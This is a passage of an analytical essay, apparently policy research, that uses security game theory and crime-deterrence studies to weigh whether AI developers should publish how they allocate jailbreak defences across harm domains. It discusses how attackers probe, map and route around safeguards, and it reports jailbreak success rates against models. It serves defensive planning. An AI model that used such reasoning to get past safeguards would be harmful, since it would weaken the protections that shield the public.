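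The same approach works in the running example. Under the simple rule, the developer draws biology's level and splits the remaining units in fixed proportions, so an attacker who learns that level knows all four, and the loss is 0.63. If the developer draws the four levels independently, the attacker learns only biology's level, and the loss is 0.45. If the developer fixes biology at 67 units and randomises the rest, the loss is 0.30, even though biology's level is no longer secret.

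A developer should keep the defences that users can easily observe steady and strong, and randomise the ones they can't see, such as the review of past conversations. But in experiments by Xu and colleagues, planning ahead recovered only about half of what the defender otherwise lost to leaks in simulated games with 20 targets, and about a third with data from Los Angeles International Airport.

### Learning the odds

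Most research on surveillance concerns attackers who learn the odds of each placement of defences but never see the current placement in time to use it. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, use the airport's police checkpoints as their example. The police place the checkpoints at random, and an attacker might watch for 20 days and strike a week later. By then the positions have changed, so the observations are useful only for estimating how often each entrance has a checkpoint.

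Watching the defender more times doesn't always help the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard protects one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. The defender loses 0.497 on average if the attacker watches once before striking, but only 0.469 if it watches twice. After two observations, the attacker has often seen each target guarded once, so it attacks the slightly more valuable one. The defender can anticipate this and guard that target more often.

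A defender can exploit such effects only if it knows how much the attacker has seen. In simulated games with payoffs between −100 and 100, An and colleagues found that the defender lost 8.2 points when it planned for ten observations but the attacker made five, and 21.7 points when it planned for five but the attacker made ten. It is therefore safer to overestimate what attackers have learned than to underestimate it.

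*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) proves that in a zero-sum game, a defender who assumes that the attacker knows the odds does nearly as well as one who plans for the exact number of observations, provided that number is large. With one guard covering one target at a time and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound in the proof allows a gap between the two defenders' payoffs of 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The paper also gives an example outside zero-sum games where the gap stays large no matter how many observations the attacker makes.

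Each observation in these models is a fresh draw of the defence levels. In practice, ten thousand requests to the same safeguard show an attacker the same draw ten thousand times, and a developer that redrew its defences every week would give attackers only 52 observations a year. Attackers would therefore learn the current week's levels long before they learned the probabilities used to set them. That order is bad for the developer, which can safely reveal the best rule for drawing the levels but not the levels themselves.

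### Making probing slower

Probing takes time and money, and a developer can make it take more. In An, Brown and colleagues' *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, the attacker decides after each observation whether to make another or attack immediately. Each new observation changes its beliefs less than the one before but costs the same, so at some point it stops observing. If success is worth 1,000 more to the attacker than failure and each observation costs 10, the attacker never makes more than about 100 observations, and doubling the cost halves that limit.

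Account limits and bans make each observation harder to get. They work best when attackers can't easily replace a lost account, which usually requires identity checks. These checks take some privacy from honest users, and researchers whose work resembles an attack may lose access. An attacker can also make do with fewer observations by probing only the domains it cares about. In Zhang and Luo's *Security Games with Partial Surveillance*, the attacker chooses which targets to watch based on its goal and the cost of watching them.

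Attackers learn less from each attempt when responses reveal less. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was an extreme case, and honest users doing AI research couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from the model's ordinary limits. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in this way. The safeguard affected few requests, but it gave many more users a reason to doubt their answers. Making it visible also had a drawback, since Anthropic warned that more harmless requests might be flagged while it refined the classifiers.

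A wide safety margin also limits what attackers can learn from a block about where the dangerous material begins, but it causes some honest users' requests to be refused. When Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August, it said that users should see far fewer interruptions when asking about lab results or symptoms, or when studying biology.

An attacker's map of the defences goes out of date when the defences change. Anthropic updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks, so a map made in June may be wrong by August. Random changes would make maps go out of date faster, but honest users would notice them too, and companies that have built products on the model would find them especially hard to accept. Steady improvements also make old maps out of date, and they are much easier to explain to customers.

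### Who gains most from a published map

Teachers and traffic police also have to decide whether to reveal where they will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the example of speeding drivers to work out when a school should announce exactly what an exam will cover. The answer depends on how hard it is for students to learn and for the school to monitor them. Students who find learning hard should be told exactly what will be tested, because they may not study at all if the exam could cover anything.

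An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten officers patrol 100 miles of road, each covering one mile, and speeding is worth $1 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $5 and the officers' positions are secret, a driver expects to pay 50 cents for each mile of speeding, so drivers speed on the whole road. Announcing the positions would at least stop speeding on the ten patrolled miles. If the fine is $20, the expected cost is $2 a mile, and secret positions stop speeding on the whole road. Announcing them would let drivers speed on the other 90 miles without being fined.

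With the $5 fine, the police could do better by announcing a stretch of just under 50 miles and patrolling it at random, so that drivers there would expect to lose more than they gain by speeding. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, likewise find that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of heavy enforcement.

A developer's equivalent of the fine is an account ban. Sparse, secret monitoring of every domain may not deter someone who can replace a free account in a minute. It could keep a business's staff careful in every domain, though, because the business has much more to lose if its verified account is banned.

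Attackers also differ in how much they can find out for themselves. A skilled group can probe every domain it cares about, so a published map of the defences saves it only a few days of work. A casual misuser who gives up after a few requests would never have made a map, and may gain more from reading one.

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps a fixed, proportional allocation secret for 40 days. Skilled groups have 30 of the 40 units of effort and learn the levels after four days. Casual misusers have the other ten units and never learn them. If both commit their effort in advance, each unit wins 0.005 before the attacker knows the levels and 0.01 afterwards. On average, the skilled groups win 0.285 and the casual misusers 0.05. Publishing the levels on the first day raises these figures to 0.30 and 0.10. The total loss rises by 0.065, about a third of the 0.20 increase calculated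 for attackers who can't probe. Casual misusers account for about three quarters of the rise, although they have only a quarter of the effort.

This probably overstates what casual misusers can do with a map, because it treats their effort as one pool. If none of them could put more than ten units into a domain, the map would help them only with fraud, not biology. Getting through the fraud defences takes just over five units and is worth 0.05 in total.

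Casual misusers can also benefit from other people's probing. Davies says that the UK AI Security Institute's testers broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Once a skilled group posts its findings, anyone who can search for them can find them, even if the developer has published nothing. A developer could check how quickly this happens by recording when outsiders first describe a weak domain online and whether misuse by unskilled accounts then rises in that domain.

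## When a public commitment beats secrecy

Every disclosure examined so far has either hurt the developer or made no difference. In some published results, however, a public commitment helps the defender, either because it takes options away from the attacker or because the attacker and the defender want different things.

### Match or withdraw

The model that Chandan and colleagues introduced in 2020 has three stages:

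1. One player publicly places part of its budget on a battlefield. It can't add to that amount or take any of it back.
2. The opponent either matches the amount and wins the battlefield, or withdraws and concedes it.
3. The two sides use whatever they have left to play an ordinary General Lotto game, in secret, over the other battlefields.

The 2020 paper considered only a weaker player committing to one battlefield. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn et al.) extended the model to stronger players and to several commitments at once.

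A weaker player never gains from committing if both sides value the battlefields alike. The stronger side can always afford to match, and matching takes equal amounts from unequal budgets. Suppose a player with 40 units faces one with 100, and commits 20 units to a battlefield worth half the total. The opponent matches, wins that battlefield, and has 80 units against 20 for the rest. The weaker player ends up with 0.06 of the total value, when it could have had 0.20 by staying secret. (It can sometimes gain if a second defender faces the same opponent, because the commitment may push the opponent towards the other defender.)

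A stronger player can gain, but only by committing more than the opponent's whole budget, so that the opponent can't match. This is expensive, so the battlefield has to be valuable enough to justify it. Let X be the budget of the player who commits and Y the opponent's budget. If X is at least 2Y, the battlefield must be worth more than Y/X of the total. If X is between Y and 2Y, it must be worth more than

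1 − (Y/X) / (3 − X/Y).

Both thresholds come from comparing a player's expected loss under public commitment with its expected loss under secrecy. A player who commits Y units to a battlefield worth v has X − Y units left to defend the remaining 1 − v. If X − Y is at least Y, the expected loss is (1 − v) · Y / (2(X − Y)). Under secrecy it is Y/(2X), so commitment is better exactly when v is greater than Y/X. The second threshold covers the case where X − Y is less than Y, which leaves the player weaker than its opponent in the final stage.

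In the running example the developer has 100 units and the attacker 40, so the threshold is 0.4. Biology, worth 0.5, is the only domain above it. If the developer commits just over 40 units to biology, the attacker has to withdraw. The developer then defends the other half of the value with 60 units, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 40/120 = 0.17, compared with 0.20 under secrecy. The table repeats the calculation for other attackers. (These and the later figures for the running example are original calculations.)

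| Attacker's budget | Share of total value a domain must exceed | Loss if secret | Loss after committing to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The threshold peaks at five ninths of the total value, when the developer has one and a half times the attacker's budget. A developer with ten times the attacker's budget could gain by committing to any domain worth more than a tenth of the total.

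The developer in the example can use the theorem twice. With biology settled, cyber makes up 60% of the remaining value, and the developer has 60 units against 40. The threshold at that ratio is 56%, so committing another 40 units to cyber also helps, and the loss falls to 0.15. The developer then has 20 units left and is the weaker side, so no further commitment can help.

Publicly committing to defend a small domain increases the total loss. The attacker would give up the chemical domain, worth 0.15, if the developer committed about 26 units to it. That is far more than the 15 units the domain gets on average under secrecy, and the total loss rises to 0.23.

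Committing too little to biology is far worse for the developer than committing too much. If it commits 39 units instead of 41, the attacker matches that and takes half the total value, a loss of 0.50. With 45 units the loss is 0.18, and with 50 it is 0.20, the same as under secrecy. A developer that is unsure of its attackers' resources should therefore commit more than its best estimate calls for, or not commit at all.

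### What the withdrawal rule does

In the ordinary Lotto game, the attacker has a strategy that wins at least 0.20 whatever the developer does. If the attacker could still use that strategy after a public commitment, no commitment could reduce the developer's loss below 0.20. Chandan and colleagues explain in a remark on their theorem that the usual min-max argument doesn't apply to their model, because a commitment also reduces the opponent's available moves. On the chosen battlefield, the attacker can only match the commitment or withdraw. The developer's loss falls from 0.20 to 0.17 only because the commitment restricts the attacker in this way.

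It is hard to think of a real attacker with these limits. In the ordinary game, an attacker with an average budget of 40 sometimes brings as many as 100 units to biology. Under the withdrawal rule, it can't bring even 41 units to biology, but it may bring up to 72 to cyber in the final stage.

Suppose we drop the rule and let the attacker's 40 units be an average everywhere. The attacker can now take biology by spending just over 40 units, which wins it about 0.0125 of the total value per unit. In the other domains, it wins only 0.0042 per unit against the developer's 60 secret units. The attacker therefore puts everything into biology, and the developer loses half the total value.

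The damage is much smaller if the developer can secretly add to its public 40 units. The 2023 model of public and secret resources by Paarporn and colleagues covers this case, and its formulas give a loss of 0.22.

| Developer's plan | Attacker's options in biology | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything random and secret | Any amount | 0.20 |
| Just over 40 public units in biology, nothing added | Match or withdraw | 0.17 |
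| 40 public units in biology, secret units may be added | Any amount | 0.22 |
| Just over 40 public units in biology, nothing added | Any amount | 0.50 |

The rule isn't justified even for attackers who do have a hard ceiling on effort, such as a person working alone with a month to spare. Against them, an announcement would do little harm, but it would not beat secrecy. As calculated earlier, 40 units in biology hold the loss to 0.17 without an announcement, and an attacker who doesn't know about them may even try biology and waste effort that could have done damage elsewhere.

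The ceiling also has to apply to the strongest attacker, but the example's 40 units are an average over all attackers. If the best-funded group could bring 60 units, the developer would have to commit 60 to biology and defend everything else with 40, and the loss would be 0.25. The theorem is correct for the game it describes, but it is a weak reason to publish an allocation when both sides value the domains alike.

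### When the two sides want different things

The argument for announcing is stronger when attackers and defenders disagree about which domains matter most. A developer may care most about biological weapons, while most of the people misusing its model want money. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the minimax theorem doesn't rule out a gain from announcing.

Paarporn and colleagues study a game with two battlefields and mirror-image values, where each battlefield is worth a lot to one side and little to the other. They find that even a weaker player can gain by publicly committing resources to the battlefield it prefers, because the opponent doesn't want to commit many resources to a battlefield it hardly values.

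For example, suppose the weaker player has 80 units and the opponent has 100, and each side's preferred battlefield accounts for 0.9 of its total value. Without a commitment, this game has three equilibria, in which the weaker player wins 0.92, 0.87 or 0.40 of its total value, and neither side can be sure which will occur. If the weaker player publicly commits about 31 units to its preferred battlefield, the opponent does best to withdraw, and the weaker player wins just over 0.92.

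A public commitment is useful mainly because it protects a player from the two worse equilibria. In the paper's example, it improves on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but on the best one usually by no more than about 1%. A player confident of reaching the best equilibrium would therefore have almost no reason to make one.

These results still use the withdrawal rule, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) does not. It uses Tullock's rule, under which more effort improves the odds without guaranteeing a win, and lets the second player respond however it likes. Announcing first gives the same result as moving simultaneously only when the ratio of the budgets equals a threshold that depends on the two sides' values. In some of the paper's examples where the leader's relative budget is above that threshold, both sides do better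 if the leader announces first.

To see how both sides can gain, suppose a developer with 100 units defends only biology and fraud against attackers with 40. Biology is worth 0.7 to the developer and 0.3 to the attackers, and the values for fraud are reversed.

| | Developer's units (biology / fraud) | Attackers' units (biology / fraud) | Developer's loss, by its own values | Attackers' winnings, by their own values |
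|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing announced | 48 / 52 | 6 / 34 | 0.195 | 0.31 |
| Best public commitment | 65 / 35 | 1 / 39 | 0.169 | 0.37 |

If the developer announces nothing, it puts more than half its effort into preventing fraud, because that is where it expects attacks. If it publicly moves 17 units to biology instead, the attackers, who never wanted biology much, almost abandon it. Fraud becomes easier for them, which may leave its victims worse off, but the developer's loss falls by about an eighth.

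This commitment is also fairly safe if the developer has misjudged its attackers. If they value the two domains exactly as the developer does, the public split of 65 and 35 loses 0.288, compared with 0.286 for the best possible split. This safety depends on Tullock's rule, so a developer should find out how sharply the odds of winning its contests rise with the resources committed before relying on this argument.

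### Leaders and followers

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other watches and replies. The earlier point that committing to the best mixed strategy doesn't hurt the leader comes from von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). It holds mainly because a leader can always announce the mixed strategy it would have used anyway.

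*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives a small example in which the leader does strictly better by committing publicly. The leader chooses *a* or *b*, and the follower chooses *c* or *d*. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, *a* gives the leader a higher payoff than *b*. A follower who can't see the leader's choice therefore expects *a* and plays *c*, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing each option half the time, the follower does equally well with *c* and *d*. By convention, the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and plays *d*, so the leader averages 2.5. A slightly higher chance of *b* would make the follower strictly prefer *d*. The leader gains by promising to play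 *b* half the time, but the promise has to be binding because, once the follower has chosen *d*, the leader would prefer to play *a* every time.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this approach to set up road checkpoints, with the help of a program called ARMOR, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used a similar program to assign marshals to flights. Both programs are designed on the assumption that attackers will learn the odds, but the agencies don't announce each day's checkpoints or which flights carry marshals. These programs are therefore not a precedent for a developer publishing its current, fixed defence levels.

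In a broad class of security games, the defender can use the same rule whether or not attackers know the odds. The main condition is that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. But *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows that this result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, and it failed in a relatively large number of the paper's experimental games with such attackers. An attacker with a jailbreak in each of two domains can attack in this way.

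Some kinds of secrecy can still do better than commitment. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station that protects three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol or two on any given day. The police lose 12 from an unopposed attack on either of the first two districts and 2 from one on the third. If they always reveal how many patrols they have, they lose an average of 6 on one-patrol days and 1.5 on two-patrol days. If they hide the second patrol, the attacker can't tell which kind of day it is and keeps attacking the first two districts. The police then guard both on two-patrol days and lose nothing, while their average loss on one-patrol days stays at 6.

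The result changes when the police gain something the attacker doesn't lose. Suppose catching an attacker in the third district is worth 8 to the police. On a strong day, openly committing to the right odds draws the attacker there, and the police end up 0.5 ahead instead of breaking even. Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the defender never does worse by hiding resources than by revealing them and committing. They also simulated games on a scale from 0, where the two sides' payoffs are unrelated, to 1, where the game is zero-sum. On average, commitment did better below about 0.93 and secrecy did better above it.

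Nobody has measured where jailbreak defence falls on that scale. Someone trying to build a weapon wants almost exactly what the developer wants to prevent. A hobbyist who breaks a model to impress friends may value success highly but do little harm, and the developer may even welcome the attempt if the hobbyist reports it. The answer probably differs by domain, so it may make sense to hide spare capacity in biology and be open about it elsewhere.

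The case for disclosure is clearer in several models of homeland security, including one in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005), where the defender prefers its allocation to be public. In some of them, the attacker has to spend something to attack, so a visible defence can deter it. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and an attempt costs 2. If the chance of success is one in five, the attacker only breaks even, and slightly more defence would give it an expected loss. An attacker who can see that defence stays away, but one who can't has to guess whether it is there, knowing that the defender would be tempted to save the money if nobody was going to attack.

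A defender has less reason to be open when it knows something about itself that the attacker doesn't. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010), a defender can tell the truth about its defences, say nothing or lie, over several rounds. The attacker is unsure of, for example, how valuable the target is or how well the defences work. Some defenders then do best by keeping quiet or lying, because this makes them look like a less attractive target. If the attacker learns at the start of each round what the defender did in the last one, secrecy and lying work for one round at most.

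A developer would find lying harder than these defenders do. Its customers and regulators read the same safeguard descriptions as its attackers, so it can't mislead one group without misleading the others. Outside testers would also expose many false claims within weeks, so saying nothing is a more realistic alternative to telling the truth than lying is.

### Whether a safeguard announcement is binding and believable

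Announcing helps only if attackers believe the developer will do what it says. In the match-or-withdraw model, the developer has good reason to cheat. If it announces 40 units in biology and the attacker withdraws, secretly moving those units to the other domains would cut its loss from 0.17 to 0.10. But an attacker who guessed this could take biology with almost no resources, and the developer's loss would be 0.60. The model avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can move the units once they are in place.

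Safeguards run on the developer's own servers, and the developer can change a classifier's threshold without telling anyone. Anthropic broke no promise when it narrowed its broad biology block in August, but it had also made no commitment that would have stopped it from weakening the defence.

Some parts of a defence are harder to undo than others. A developer can't recover the months specialists spent training a classifier, and a trained classifier costs comparatively little to run. A published safety policy also creates some commitment, because abandoning it would attract criticism. A contract or legal duty would be more binding, particularly if an outside body could check compliance. Staff hours and computing power are easy to move, so a promise about next year's spending on each domain would probably not convince many attackers.

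Attackers also need evidence that the defence exists. In the police example, the station can hide a patrol but can't display one it doesn't have, so any patrol the attacker sees is real. But a developer with weak safeguards could publish the same confident description as one with strong safeguards. Test results are more convincing. For example, a public bug bounty is risky for a developer with weak defences because strangers would soon collect the rewards and might talk about it. The 100,000 attempts against Anthropic's cyber safeguards without a universal jailbreak are therefore better evidence than a statement that the safeguards are strong, although Anthropic ran the programme and chose what to report. Tests by a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute are more independent.

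Odds are harder to demonstrate than fixed levels of defence. An observer at an airport can count checkpoints every day and compare the totals with the announced odds. If a developer redraws its allocation of red-teaming hours only before each release, outsiders may see a handful of draws a year, too few to tell whether it follows the odds it announced. The developer could let an auditor inspect the draws, but attackers would then have to trust the auditor.

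The announcement can deter attackers only if it also states a level of defence that they can compare with their own resources. The closest published example is Anthropic's target for cyber, which is to hold off top experts for several days. That should deter a person with a free weekend, but a skilled team with a month available would learn from it that they probably have enough time to succeed. In the running example, committing 41 units to biology deters the attacker, but committing 39 does not.

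## Where deterred attackers go

In the match-or-withdraw game, an attacker that withdraws from biology uses its 40 units on the other three domains. Real attackers have more choices. They can try another kind of harm on the same model, or switch to another developer's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They can also give up.

An attacker's move is an improvement if it lowers the expected harm, which is the harm a successful attack would do multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting through a developer's biology defences, and success would do 0.5 units of harm on the scale of the running example. The expected harm is 0.10. The developer then publishes convincing evidence of its defences, and the attacker goes elsewhere. The chances of success in this table are invented.

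| Attacker's choice | Chance of success | Expected harm through the developer's model | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with biology | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fraud on the same model | 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Biology on a rival's weakly defended model | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Biology on a less capable open-weight model | 10% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Give up | 0% | 0 | 0 |

All four moves look like a success to the developer, but the move to the rival's model triples the total harm. If every deterred attacker either gives up or turns to the rival, the public gains only when fewer than a third turn to the rival.

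### Attackers with unknown preferences

In the homeland security model that Bier developed with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, an attacker sees every defence and then picks one target. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target, but can lower an attack's chance of success at any of them by spending more there. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance of success and attacks the target with the highest product. Strengthening one target therefore makes an attack on the others more likely.

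A target can therefore be too secure. Suppose attackers choose between chemical and biological misuse, an attack on biology succeeds 40% of the time, and attackers choose each domain with probability proportional to its chance of success. (The model gives this result if the attacker's values for the two domains are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.) With the running example's values, the expected loss is as follows.

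| Chance that a chemical attack succeeds | Share of attackers who choose chemical | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.163 |
| 43% | 52% | 0.130 |
| 100% | 71% | 0.164 |

Cutting the chance of a successful chemical attack from 43% to 10% would increase the total loss, even if it required no resources, because more attackers would switch to biological attacks.

If the alternative to biology is fraud, which is worth only 0.05, the best plan in the model is to leave fraud almost undefended. The loss falls from 0.161 when fraud succeeds 10% of the time to 0.093 when it always succeeds. This assumes that scammers turn to biological weapons when fraud is blocked, which hardly any would, so the argument is only reasonable for domains that attract the same people.

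Bier gives another reason to leave targets undefended, which doesn't depend on such switching. When a defender has very many equally attractive targets, the chance of an attack on any one of them is too small to justify the cost of protecting it. A language model can help with thousands of minor harms, so this argument supports concentrating specialised defences on a few serious ones.

A public allocation helps this defender by steering attackers towards less damaging targets. This result assumes that the first units of defence do the most good, as in a contest where effort gradually improves the odds. Bier expects secrecy to be more useful when defences come in indivisible pieces, like air marshals, or when attackers work out what a defender values from what it protects. Some hackers take pride in breaking into the best-defended systems, so a published claim of strength could attract them.

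Bier's attacker also has an outside option, meaning anything else it could do with its effort, including attacking someone else. A small improvement in a poor outside option makes defence more worthwhile because attackers become easier to deter, but improving an already good one makes defence less worthwhile because few attackers will come anyway. An open-weight model that can do the same job is one such option. As open-weight models improve, a developer gains less from blocking help that those models already give. Anthropic's intended limit on which software flaws Fable 5 may find follows the same logic.

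### Spending that gives away a weakness

A developer sometimes learns that one of its domains is weaker than outsiders think. Moving defensive effort there helps protect it, but if the move is public, attackers may guess the reason. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyses this dilemma as a signalling game, in which attackers draw conclusions from what the defender does.

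For example, suppose a hidden flaw gives attackers a 60% chance of success in one domain, and a third of them try it. One in five of all attackers succeeds there. If a visible increase in spending leads half of them to try it, the spending has to bring their chance of success below 40% to reduce that share.

Powell finds that the defender's best allocation depends on how much an extra unit of defence achieves at a vulnerable site. If vulnerable sites are at least as hard to improve as others, the defender generally does best to allocate its resources as though it did not know about the vulnerability. If they are easier to improve, fixing the weakness may matter more than hiding it.

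Both cases occur in jailbreak defence. A domain that is weak because nobody has built a classifier for it should be easy to improve, so the developer can build one even though attackers will notice. Other domains are weak because harmful and harmless requests look alike, and more spending there may achieve little. A sudden public increase in spending on such a domain could attract more attackers than it stops. If the developer can strengthen the domain without announcing it, it can avoid this problem, at least until attackers notice the change.

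### Gaining at another defender's expense

The three-player game in Chandan and colleagues' paper has two defenders who face the same adversary on separate fronts and don't cooperate. Each defender has fewer resources than the adversary. The first may publicly commit some of its budget to one of its battlefields, under the same match-or-withdraw rule as in the two-player game. The adversary then divides the rest of its budget between the two fronts, and the players contest the remaining battlefields in ordinary General Lotto games.

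Suppose the adversary has 100 units, the first defender 90 and the second 80. The first front is worth 1.5, including one battlefield worth 0.5, and the second front is worth 1. Without an announcement, the adversary sends all 100 units to the first front, because each unit wins more value there.

Now the first defender commits just under 10 units to the battlefield worth 0.5. The adversary matches them, takes the battlefield and has about 90 units left. The rest of the first front is worth 1, the same as the second front, but is slightly more heavily defended. The adversary therefore sends about 80 units to the second front and only 10 to the first.

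| | First defender's loss | Second defender's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Public commitment | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

The announcement helps the defender who makes it, but the two defenders together lose more than before.

The paper's formula for the commitment is t = X₁ − (φ₁ − v)X₂/φ₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the defenders' budgets, φ₁ and φ₂ are the values of their fronts, and v is the value of the chosen battlefield. This amount leaves both fronts with the same value per unit of defence, and committing slightly less makes the adversary favour the second. The theorem applies when the adversary initially favours the first front, the battlefield is valuable enough for the adversary to match the commitment, and weaker attacks elsewhere make up for losing that battlefield.

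Most of the gain in this example comes from giving up the battlefield rather than from showing strength. If the first defender had simply conceded it and kept all 90 units for the rest of its front, its loss would have been 0.58. A developer could hardly use this strategy openly, because it would mean letting attackers get one kind of harmful help so that they would go to a competitor for the other kinds.

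The game also treats the two fronts as separate prizes. But if two AI models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker who gets it from one doesn't need the other. The model with the weaker defences then determines the public's risk, and when the developer with the stronger defences announces them, attackers mainly learn which model to avoid.

### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Car theft provides the best field evidence on whether visible protection moves crime. Lojack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that police can activate and track after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one, so thieves had to consider the risk with every car.

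Lojack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and had spread to 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) found that its presence was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Other crime rates hardly changed, which suggests that thieves did not simply switch to other crimes.

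Owners who paid for Lojack received less than 10% of the total benefit, since a hidden tracker doesn't make thieves avoid the car that contains it. Ayres and Levitt concluded that people would buy far too few trackers.

In Mexico, Ford in effect made the same device visible, because its dealers advertised which models had it. From 2001 it installed Lojack in selected new models in four states, at no extra charge. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, analysed every theft reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state, because thieves might have moved to unprotected cars, which made those cars unsuitable as an ordinary comparison group.

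Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 22 a year, so 18% of the deterred thefts had moved there. The risk of theft for these models rose by 156% in the nearest states, while the increases further away were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study found no clear shift to other models, probably because thieves wanted parts for particular cars.

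Jailbreakers may behave similarly. Someone who wants help with a particular harm will probably try another AI model before choosing a different harm. But opening another account is easier than travelling to another state to steal a car, so more than 18% might move. If exactly 18% moved and the rest gave up, the total harm in the invented example would still fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

The American result is harder to apply to jailbreaks because a jailbreaker who meets an unexpected classifier loses only a few seconds, while a thief who takes a car with a hidden tracker risks arrest. Hidden protection, like secret monitoring, should deter people from attacking other domains only if they have a lot to lose by getting caught.

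One detail from Mexico supports that kind of secrecy. Owners had to pay to keep the service after the first year, and only 60% did, but thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so protecting some cars deterred thieves nearly as well as protecting all of them. A developer that reviewed only some domains might get a similar effect if it announced the monitoring but not which domains it covered.

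### Announced police checks

As in the speeding example, police can sometimes deter more people by announcing a concentrated check than by spreading the same effort in secret. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, point out that this works only if offenders can't easily leave the group being checked. In their example, people are deterred only if they are certain to be caught, so police who can check half the population halve crime by announcing that they will check the half with brown eyes.

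The researchers tested their theory with records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced some of their speed checks in advance. The records covered about 6.5 million passing cars between 2000 and 2003. On the two main roads, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing a speed camera from 1–2% to 20–24%. Speeding there fell by 5–19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. On a third, shorter road it fell by 2–9%.

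Jailbreakers can change domain or model easily, so an announced crackdown on one domain would probably deter fewer of them, and move more, than a crackdown based on eye colour or one on Belgian motorways. People can't change their eye colour, and Belgian drivers who left the motorway faced slow country roads with traffic lights. Eeckhout and colleagues argue that few drivers would have left, but they couldn't measure this because they had data only from major highways.

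*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where drivers could avoid police checkpoints by taking other roads. Some police stations always checked for drunk drivers at the best location, while others moved their checkpoints at random among the best three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, but fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers quickly learned where the fixed checkpoints were, and the police there caught fewer and fewer drunk drivers.

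Jailbreakers resemble the Rajasthan drivers more than the Belgian ones. But the police could rotate their checkpoints among all the promising roads, while an AI developer can move its defences only among domains on its own models and cannot defend a competitor's.

### Moves between AI models

Attackers have a reason to switch models, because finding a jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests cost more than a hundred times as much on the best-defended models as on the weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The attacker may eventually settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff, but may also find a model that complies.

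Deterred attackers can also turn to open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every undisguised harmful request, but that jailbreaks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain tested. One jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody can ban an attacker who runs the model on a private computer. The harm therefore depends mainly on how much less knowledge the open model contains than the closed one. Deterring an attacker from a closed model may also deprive its developer of the chance to notice and report the attempt.

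Attackers may also move to another model after a refusal, but publication lets them do so sooner. Suppose an attacker has 30 hours and would waste ten of them on a well-defended model before turning to a rival's, which takes 25 hours to get through. The attacker would run out of time, but would succeed by reading about the first model's defences and starting with the rival's model. If the rival's defences took only ten minutes to get through, publication would make almost no difference, because the attacker would have time to try both models.

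A developer deciding what to publish sees misuse of its own model fall but may not see it rise elsewhere. Bier finds that two defenders who each protect their own target spend more in total than one defender responsible for both, because part of each one's spending moves attackers to the other's target. But most of the harm from misuse falls on others, which gives developers a reason to spend too little. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

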